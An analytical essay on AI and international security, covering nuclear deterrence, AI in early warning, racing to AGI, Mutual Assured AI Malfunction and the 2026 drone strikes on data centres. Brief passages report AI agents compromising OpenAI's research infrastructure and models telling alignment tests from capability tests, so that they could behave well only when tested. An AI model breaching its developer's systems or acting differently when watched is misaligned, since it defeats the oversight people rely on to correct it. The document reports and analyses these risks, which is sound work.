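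*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) warns that states would take high-risk steps to preserve deterrence if they thought advanced AI threatened it. In Schelling's model, such fears raise h, the expected reward for a surprise attack, even if the real reward has not changed. Uncertainty can also restrain an attacker, however. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist that AI could be a "fog of war machine" that makes deception easier. An attacker who suspected that many of its targets were decoys would have less reason to strike. But the defender may not know how well its deception is working, and may raise its alert level anyway.

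### AI inside warning and command systems

Governments are also starting to use AI in their own nuclear systems. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to do so, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* also describes the process as under way. Both publications come from organisations that campaign to reduce nuclear danger, and governments disclose few details. According to the Modern War Institute, the head of US Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, told senators in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

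AI could improve early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could help them process, check and present information better. A leader who learned of a launch sooner, or got better evidence that an alarm was false, would have more time to think. Unlike human operators, software also does not get tired or angry.

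Even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. A system that never missed an attack and gave a false alarm only once in 100,000 days, or about every 270 years, would be wrong in ten out of eleven alarms. If AI cut the false alarms tenfold, half of all alarms would still be false. Someone would need to check each alarm against other evidence, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

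Horowitz adds that developers would have to train such a system largely on simulated attacks, since there have been almost no real ones. It might fail in a situation that nobody had simulated, and an enemy might feed it false data. Human supervisors might not catch the errors. In one experiment he cites, people who used a very reliable but imperfect automated aid to monitor a system did worse than people who had no aid. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

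Horowitz's theory is that the danger will change with experience. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, and after some accidents they may trust it too little. Distrust can also be dangerous if officers ignore a system that has correctly identified a false alarm. Eventually their trust may come to match what the system can do, but a military might start using AI for warning while it still trusts the technology too much.

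States that doubt their second-strike capability have the most reason to take that risk. Horowitz thinks authoritarian governments have another reason, because they may not trust their officers to carry out a launch order. North Korea has both reasons. In 2022 it declared that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately". It may have meant standing orders to officers rather than a machine, and it had an interest in discouraging attacks on its leaders. Some governments have promised to keep humans in control, but Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher cited by the Modern War Institute, points out that it is often unclear whether such promises cover the assessment of early warnings, which could largely determine what a leader decides.

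## Would a lead in AI let one state dominate the others?

A state with a large enough lead in AI might not need a nuclear first strike to get its way. It would have a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition. The paper mainly discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.

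A lead in AI too small to let one state dominate the others still matters, since it can make the leading state richer or better at spying. But the argument for racing to AGI depends on a lead large enough for dominance, because a state that loses an ordinary competition can catch up later.

### Why a small lead might grow

People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage usually start with AI's effect on AI research. Better models help researchers build the next models sooner, and those models speed up the research again. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and a very fast version of it is called an intelligence explosion.

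A lead in AI capability grows only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose two countries follow the same path six months apart, and their AI's capability takes 12 months to double the first time. If every later doubling also takes 12 months, the leader's AI stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, the leader's AI is almost eight times as capable after ten doublings, which take about four and a half years. If each doubling takes a quarter more time than the one before, the leader's AI is only 15 per cent more capable after five doublings. The follower is six months behind in all three cases, so the length of the lag alone does not determine the size of the leader's advantage.

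The leader would then have to turn its better AI into power. Large numbers of AI systems could speed up weapons design, cyber operations and economic growth by doing the work of engineers, scientists and intelligence analysts. If AI made military research ten times faster in both countries, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at today's pace. Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose technologies have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. The marine chronometer, intended for commercial shipping, helped European navies threaten countries that had been out of their reach.

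*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI surpassed people at most tasks. However, AI experts are not necessarily experts on factories or armies.

### How much does AI already speed up AI research?

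OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on its own research. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. High-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output.

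OpenAI published a second report in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main results. In October, agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still described humans as central to the work.

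These are a company's measurements of itself. They cover how much work the agents do, not how much faster AI improves. If agents did 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would be only 3.6 times faster. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and it expects computing power to limit progress too.

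Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled what each researcher at Anthropic achieved. He based this on Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. The estimate appears in METR's *Notes*, which METR describes as rough and partly speculative.

More direct evidence comes from pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to be an assistant. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's results since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the data for METR. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster.

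This does not mean that AI made research seven times faster. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer suggests instead that OpenAI solved a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, and could then apply two years of human research and unused computing power at once. Loss also doesn't measure what models learn in later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. METR has also noted that two broader capability indices show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

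The next year or two should help show whether improvements in AI are speeding up later ones. If recent progress came from a backlog of ideas and computing power, it would soon slow as the backlog ran out, whereas a true feedback loop would keep loss falling quickly. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, made partly by AI, could come as early as 2027. The evidence so far shows that AI is speeding up research at the leading companies, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

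### How far behind are Chinese developers?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general capability index. The average gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so the gap is a rough measure of China's position. AISI found a similar lag of four to seven months in hacking.

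Earlier gaps closed and then opened again. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. Catching up was easier then because OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. By that time, OpenAI was ahead again because it had released o1-preview, a model that reasoned at length before answering.

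Comparing public models may understate the American lead. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model, and a company could use such models to speed up its research for months before releasing anything. If it stopped releasing its best models, competitors could no longer train their own on the answers those models give, and would have to steal the weights or make the same discoveries themselves. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so outsiders cannot measure the gap.

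### From better models to national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters as much as people in AI companies think. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that states have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, even when other states led in the newest industries. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger industrial power. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, which a large supply of mechanical engineers made possible. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and some computer chips, but computing spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

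Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) applied the idea to armed forces, using electricity as their main case. They concluded that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but slowly, and favour countries with strong civilian industries in those technologies. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's summary, Ding and Dafoe think states are unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. A state that designs a better weapon still has to build factories, test the weapon, train crews and change how its forces fight.

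Former navy secretary Richard Danzig similarly told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process". They estimated in February 2026 that the United States had more than five million AI chips. In a day, these chips could produce several times as much text as all the books ever written, but nobody had found a way to use that much output to transform national power.

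The early nuclear age also shows how hard it can be to use a technological lead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. For much of that time, the United States had at most a few dozen bombs.

Ding's historical evidence may understate how fast AI could spread, because advanced AI might design factories and teach people how to use it, which electricity could not do. Cyber operations also need little manufacturing, since a state can copy a capable AI agent onto as many suitable computers as it has. A lead in AI should therefore increase a state's power in computer networks well before it adds ships or missiles. Ding's argument is strong against the idea that a lead of a few months would bring world domination within a year or two, but it is weaker if the lead keeps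 growing for a decade.

There may also be no single level of AI at which the leader can defeat everyone below it. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15, while a state only slightly behind could still defend itself. Whether a lead of a few months is enough to dominate then depends on how many levels AI advances in that time, and nobody knows whether the doublings will speed up or slow down.

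### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing to AGI when its main aim in AI policy is to build AGI first. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race in this way, through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

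The argument assumes that AGI is possible soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a state's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that others are racing or will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the choice by scoring how good each outcome is for a state, and they intend only the order of the scores to be meaningful.

| Outcome for one state | The case for racing | After adding the risks of a race | After also doubting that the winner could dominate |
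|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the scores in the first column, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both states race and each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that with the scores in the last column, racing is not always the better choice.

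That is true only in a strict sense. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back are both worth 3, but if the rival races, racing is worth 1 and holding back is worth 0. So any fixed chance that the rival will race is still a reason to race.

Their case has to depend on another of their arguments, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose racing would certainly provoke the rival into racing too. Holding back is then better if the chance that the rival races even if the state holds back is below two thirds, using the scores in the last column, or below one third, using those in the first. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits, which would make mutual restraint more attractive.

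### Can the race be won?

Only one state can win, and Rendall and colleagues stress that it might not be the United States. American models are only months ahead of published Chinese models, and leading companies cannot yet reliably protect their model weights from foreign intelligence services. A leader might not even know it was ahead, because AI ability is much harder to measure than the number of missiles a state has.

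Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to AGI. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. China has not imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons research, and its companies publish the weights of some of their best models. The United States has also loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do.

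This evidence is a good guide to what companies and governments do openly, but a weaker guide to what China's leaders intend, since a government planning a secret programme would have reason to appear unconcerned. Chinese companies' alleged copying of American models does not establish those intentions either, because the companies would want to catch up for commercial reasons even if their government had no plan to dominate anyone.

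### Would winning make the winner safe?

A state whose AGI follows its instructions perfectly could still face several dangers. A rival that expected to lose might attack before the winner could use its advantage. Leaders or a small group inside the winning country could use AGI to seize power, so Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on AGI might produce an American dictator. Competition could also push people to hand more and more decisions to AI, until they no longer controlled their own institutions.

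The winner would also have to decide what to do with its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that the United States use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that the United States would have to either intimidate China into accepting the regime or disarm China and overthrow its government with bearable losses. Disarming China looks unlikely for some years. If the leading state could not disarm its rival and expected to lose its advantage soon, it might feel pressure to use that advantage while it could.

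### Could the winner control what it builds?

Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its makers intend, and the leading companies admit they have not solved it for systems that improve themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in its September report that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that uncertainty about alignment makes it necessary to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

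Control has already failed on a smaller scale. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks. Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. METR researchers compared 19 alignment tests with 36 capability tests and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave well only during the test.

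Racing makes these problems harder to solve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A test showing that the next model is too dangerous to build is also of little use if the state developing it is unwilling to stop.

### The best reply from those who want to stay ahead

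Aschenbrenner accepts that AGI is dangerous and argues that this is a reason to stay ahead. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), because the leader can use part of it to work on safety. A country that is a year ahead can stop for six months to fix a problem and still be first, but one that is a month ahead cannot. On this view, a close race is the most dangerous kind, and American restraint could make the race closer if China did not hold back too. Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make totalitarian rule permanent, a fear that Rendall and colleagues call reasonable.

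Other supporters of racing add that alignment researchers need to study powerful models, and that such models could do some of the research. Slowing AI development might therefore also slow safety research.

This is a good argument for having a lead, but a weaker one for developing AI as fast as possible. A country can also protect its lead by guarding its models' weights or restricting chip exports, neither of which requires less safety testing. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

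The United States may not be far enough ahead of China to pause AI development for long. If China is four months behind, an American pause of three months would leave a lead of one month. Pausing a single project may also not slow a company much. In August, new security rules at OpenAI cut the computing power used for one kind of experiment on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week, but similar work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed.

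Some of the people building the leading models now want to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Kaplan also supports shared measures for pacing development. If American companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others, but they could still lose it to China unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

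## Would a state attack a rival's AI programme to stop it?

A state that is losing a race to AGI could try to stop the leader instead of catching up. Governments have attacked foreign weapons programmes before. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked Iranian centrifuges. None of those countries had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so an attack on either's AI programme would be far more dangerous than those earlier attacks.

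### Why a state might fight before its rival gets stronger

War destroys things both sides want, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers was the commitment problem, which arises when a state cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later have reason to break. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but no court can hold it to them once it is stronger. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large shift in power can cause war for this reason even if both sides know each other's strength and aims.

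Suppose two states share a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each period. A war would permanently decide who gets it and would cost each side 0.1 per period. Each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A state with an even chance of winning now can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period from fighting, which adds up to 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.

If the state waits while its rival grows stronger, it can get at most the whole prize in the current period, worth 1. After that, the rival has no reason to give it more than it could win by fighting then. If the state's chance of winning has fallen to p, fighting would get it p − 0.1 per period, and all the later periods together would be worth 9(p − 0.1) today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 9(p − 0.1). The state fights now if this is less than 4, the value of fighting now, which happens if p will fall below about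 0.43.

If the two states could split the prize equally for ever, each would get 5, and both would prefer that to war. The declining state still fights because it cannot count on an equal split once its rival is stronger.

The threshold of 0.43, which makes war look very easy to start, depends on the assumptions. If the declining state could always obtain the best terms its rival would accept without fighting, it would attack only if p were going to fall below about 0.23. The cost of war matters even more. If war cost each side 0.4 per period, as a nuclear war easily could, fighting now would be worth only 1. The state could get that much from one period of peace on generous terms, even if it received nothing afterwards, so it would never gain by attacking.

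*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to superintelligence. People who want the United States to race to build it usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If both assumptions are true, China has a strong reason to attack before the United States finishes, so supporters of racing cannot easily assume that rivals would let the United States succeed.

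### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state that fears a rival's future strength may not need to fight a full war if it can damage the AI programme that would produce that strength. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. If every state expects this, none has much to gain from making such a bid.

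Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A state would start by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly sabotage the project so that training failed or produced a weaker model than planned. If that was not enough, it could use open cyber attacks to interrupt work at data centres. The next step would be to strike the data centres physically, although they think this would probably be unnecessary. At the top of the ladder, the state could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

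MAIM can work only if each side knows which projects would provoke an attack, can see those projects and can disable them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to tell each other what they would not tolerate and the steps by which they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and giving rivals some ability to inspect projects.

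The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. A nuclear power tolerates its enemy having nuclear weapons but threatens to retaliate if the enemy uses them, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack while its rival is still building its AI. In the example above, a state could use sabotage to keep p close to one half.

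Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that it is unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. According to a reply posted below their article, it is both, because large AI projects are already vulnerable to sabotage and states should try to keep them that way. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal to a general audience, adds that the United States should say openly that a rival's bid for superintelligence will provoke retaliation, and should build up the cyber weapons and surveillance to back up the threat.

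### What would trigger an attack?

A large nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could keep advancing without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. Governments also regard training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. For MAIM to work, they would have to treat some training projects almost as acts of war.

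In their reply to Wildeford and Delaney, defenders of MAIM suggest that states should not tolerate thousands of AI systems carrying out fully automated AI research. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* calls this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguishes it from today's research, in which AI only assists people. The reply adds that a recursion would probably take months, during which rivals could detect and disrupt it.

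That is a sensible place to draw the line, but outsiders may have trouble seeing when a company crosses it. OpenAI's agents are completing a growing share of their research tasks without human help, so the shift from assisted to automated research may have no clear date. A foreign intelligence service would have to work out from partial information how much of the research people at the company still did. Its government would then have to decide within months whether to attack, probably while its own experts disagreed.

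Leaders might also fail to see a threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by IAPS, the think tank where Delaney works, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China might not react until it is too late.

### Could saboteurs find the project and stop it?

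A state that feared sabotage could put data centres underground or spread the work over many sites. Wildeford and Delaney think advances in distributed computing could make this easier. Defenders of MAIM reply that the largest projects still need huge, concentrated amounts of computing power, which other states can find and disrupt. If that changes, they want governments to agree to keep their computing centralised and unprotected enough for deterrence to work.

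At present, MAIM's defenders seem right about visibility. A very large data centre is hard to hide, and IAPS thinks the United States probably cannot stop China from following technical progress inside American AI projects. Weak security at leading companies makes theft easier, but it would also help MAIM work. Better security would protect the models but leave rivals less certain about what a company was doing. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions or automating AI research.

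Even if the saboteurs find the right data centre, the victim can rebuild it or move the training elsewhere. Iraq responded to the loss of its reactor in 1981 by starting a secret nuclear weapons programme. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that this kind of deterrence assumes other states can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence.

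The best answer to this objection is that a delay can be enough. The threat to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, so it only has to keep that gap from growing too large. If China is four months behind and sabotage delays the leading American project by six, China ends up two months ahead. But then the United States has the same reason to attack. MAIM could produce a series of such attacks instead of the mutual restraint its supporters hope for, especially if each side thought it could get away with one more.

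A company may also mistake covert sabotage for an engineering fault, in which case the sabotage slows the project but nobody takes it as a warning to stop. In a tense period, a government might make the opposite mistake, blaming an internal failure on a foreign state and retaliating. OpenAI found such a failure in July, when it discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

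### Would the victim hit back?

A threat to sabotage a rival's project is believable only if the state making it would accept the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyber attack. A missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might fear possible future domination less than an immediate risk of nuclear war.

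Suppose China's leaders saw a 30 per cent chance that an American AI project would let the United States dominate China, and sabotage had an even chance of stopping the project. Sabotage would then reduce the risk of domination by 15 percentage points. If they considered nuclear war twice as bad as domination, sabotage would be worthwhile only if it carried less than a 7.5 per cent chance of nuclear war. Quiet interference with a training run might meet that condition, but a missile attack on American soil probably would not.

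Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States rejects MAIM, promises massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, strengthens their defences and hides their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear limits. The commitment problem suggests it could be very dangerous, however. A rival that could neither see the project nor easily stop it, and that still expected the United States to dominate it, would have only drastic options left. It might also attack before the new defences were ready.

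Some of Wildeford and Delaney's points build on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "compelling" but rejects its reliance on threats of attack. It proposes that the great powers restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies more resilient.

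States already spy on each other's AI companies, and covert sabotage seems likely if they become more worried. Judging by past cyber operations, they could often carry it out without starting a war. Open strikes on a nuclear power's data centres are much less likely, and the threat of them may not deter anyone.

### When would an attack be most likely?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND paper, examines the politics of deciding whether to launch such an attack. Its evidence is theoretical and comes from applying a framework to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

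Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the framework's four variables from the later published version: the expected shift in the balance of power (including its size and speed), how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how certain leaders are that the rival will fight or bully them once it is stronger. An attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, particularly if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state's advantage to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that falls behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

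Burdette and Demelash also found that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, whereas MAIM is mainly about a weaker state attacking the leader. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the published version, keeps this finding. A state that has AGI may be more willing to attack because it knows what AGI can do, while a state that is behind has only forecasts. The leader may also have better weapons and expect to suffer less from retaliation. A rival that had almost caught up might therefore be in more danger of attack than the leader had been.

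Some American analysts are already considering attacks by the United States. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*. In it, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, wrote that the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres involved, if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to reaching AGI first. According to a South China Morning Post report quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*, he said agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Nothing public suggests that the government has adopted Stokes's proposal, but Chinese officials may still read it as a sign of American intentions.

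Leaders' beliefs about AGI could therefore determine whether they attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which people played US policymakers. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Clark warns that advisers who explain how powerful AI may become help leaders prepare, but could also persuade them that they have to attack.

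Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but might also leave them unprepared for AI that escapes control. They find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over computing that seems harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly in an intelligence explosion.

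Another worry is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An attack on its chip factories, or a blockade of the island, would damage the American AI industry without a strike on American territory. China already has other reasons to want control of Taiwan, and fear of falling behind in AI might add to them. AI rivalry may be more likely to lead to war this way than through a missile attack on an American data centre.

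### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Armed forces attacked working data centres in two wars during 2026. In March, during its war with the United States, Iran struck Amazon sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that some customers' data was permanently lost.

Russia began attacking data centres and other digital infrastructure in Ukraine in mid-September, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The attacks interrupted internet access for 100,000 households, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). One of them, on 25 September, hit a district of Kyiv and killed several people.

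In October, Ukraine attacked data centres in Russia. A drone strike caused a fire at a site in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, a large Russian internet company, which had to suspend operations there. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, said it had disabled several modules at Yandex's 63-megawatt data centre in the Kaluga region. Fire Point has an interest in reporting success, but Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* also describes parts of the site as offline. Ukraine attacked three Yandex data centres in about a week, according to Teraz.sk's *Ukrajinské drony zasiahli dátové centrum spoločnosti Sberbank* (2026).

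On 14 October, Ukrainian drones attacked a data centre that the state-controlled bank Sberbank was building in Balakovo, a senior Sberbank executive confirmed (The Moscow Times, *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks*, 2026). The regional governor said the drone attack on the city killed one person and damaged homes (The Insider, *Ukrainian drones attack Russia's largest Sberbank data center*, 2026). *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia* (Sofia, 2026) reports that the site may have been intended for Russia's most powerful supercomputer.

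These attacks weaken one of Wildeford and Delaney's arguments. They wrote that governments saw missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale", but three governments have now ordered attacks on data centres. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks as a new front in war. The attacks also show that drones can interrupt a large data centre's work and sometimes destroy the data it stores.

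The attacks are much weaker evidence that a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI. All of them took place in wars that began for other reasons, between countries that were already bombing each other's infrastructure. The data centres also provided ordinary services, so the attackers had reasons to hit them unrelated to advanced AI. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the Ukrainian strikes as "appearing to target" Russia's AI plans, which is an inference about motive. Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centres for weeks, so Ukraine may just have been retaliating.

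Ukraine struck data centres in Russia, a nuclear-armed state, without provoking a nuclear response. But Russia had already endured years of drone attacks on its refineries and air bases, and its leaders had no reason to think a few damaged buildings threatened the country's survival. The same strikes in peacetime, against a project that a government considered essential to its future, could provoke a much stronger response. No one has published a measurement of how much any of these attacks delayed the development of an AI model.

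### Protecting data centres and reassuring rivals

Burdette and Demelash recommend making preventive attacks less attractive by spreading AI work over several well-protected data centres with spare capacity. An attacker would then have to hit many targets to cause the same delay. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. They want the United States to prepare for rapid changes in its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons and to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the AI race or slow it down.

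This advice contradicts MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to remain vulnerable. Which side is right depends on how a state reacts when it can no longer sabotage its rival. If it decides to live with the rival's progress, protection prevents war, but if it expects to be dominated, it may look for other targets or strike before the protection is complete. Protection is therefore safer if that state also has some reason to believe it will survive losing the race.

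*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could give other states that reason. It uses "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival even if AI would make this easy. It argues that restraint would serve American interests, because even a war the United States was likely to win could be extremely damaging. The United States made a similar choice at times during the Cold War by designing its nuclear forces more for stability than for winning a nuclear war.

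A promise is easy to make, so the United States would need to back it up. One way is to ensure that breaking the promise would hurt the United States. For example, a president could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that going back on the pledge would damage America's reputation. International relations scholars call this tying hands, a form of costly signalling, in which a state accepts some disadvantage to show that it means what it says.

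Patell and Guest identify two reasons why costly signals may fail here. First, AI could change the balance of power so much that today's costs would no longer matter. An aggressive government could accept the cost, pretend to be restrained until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its promise. By then, other countries might be unable to punish it, and American voters might not want to. Second, intentions change. A sincere president will eventually leave office, and the prospect of overwhelming power could tempt even a leader who was sincere when making the promise.

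A stronger approach is for the United States to act now to make it difficult or impossible for itself to destroy or subjugate its rivals later. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The more practical measures they consider include diplomacy, instructions in AI models to respect other states' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents models from acquiring certain abilities. They also consider changes to government procedures and to the rules on who can take the country to war. Rivals would have to be able to check many of these measures, and some of the strongest would need technology that does not exist yet.

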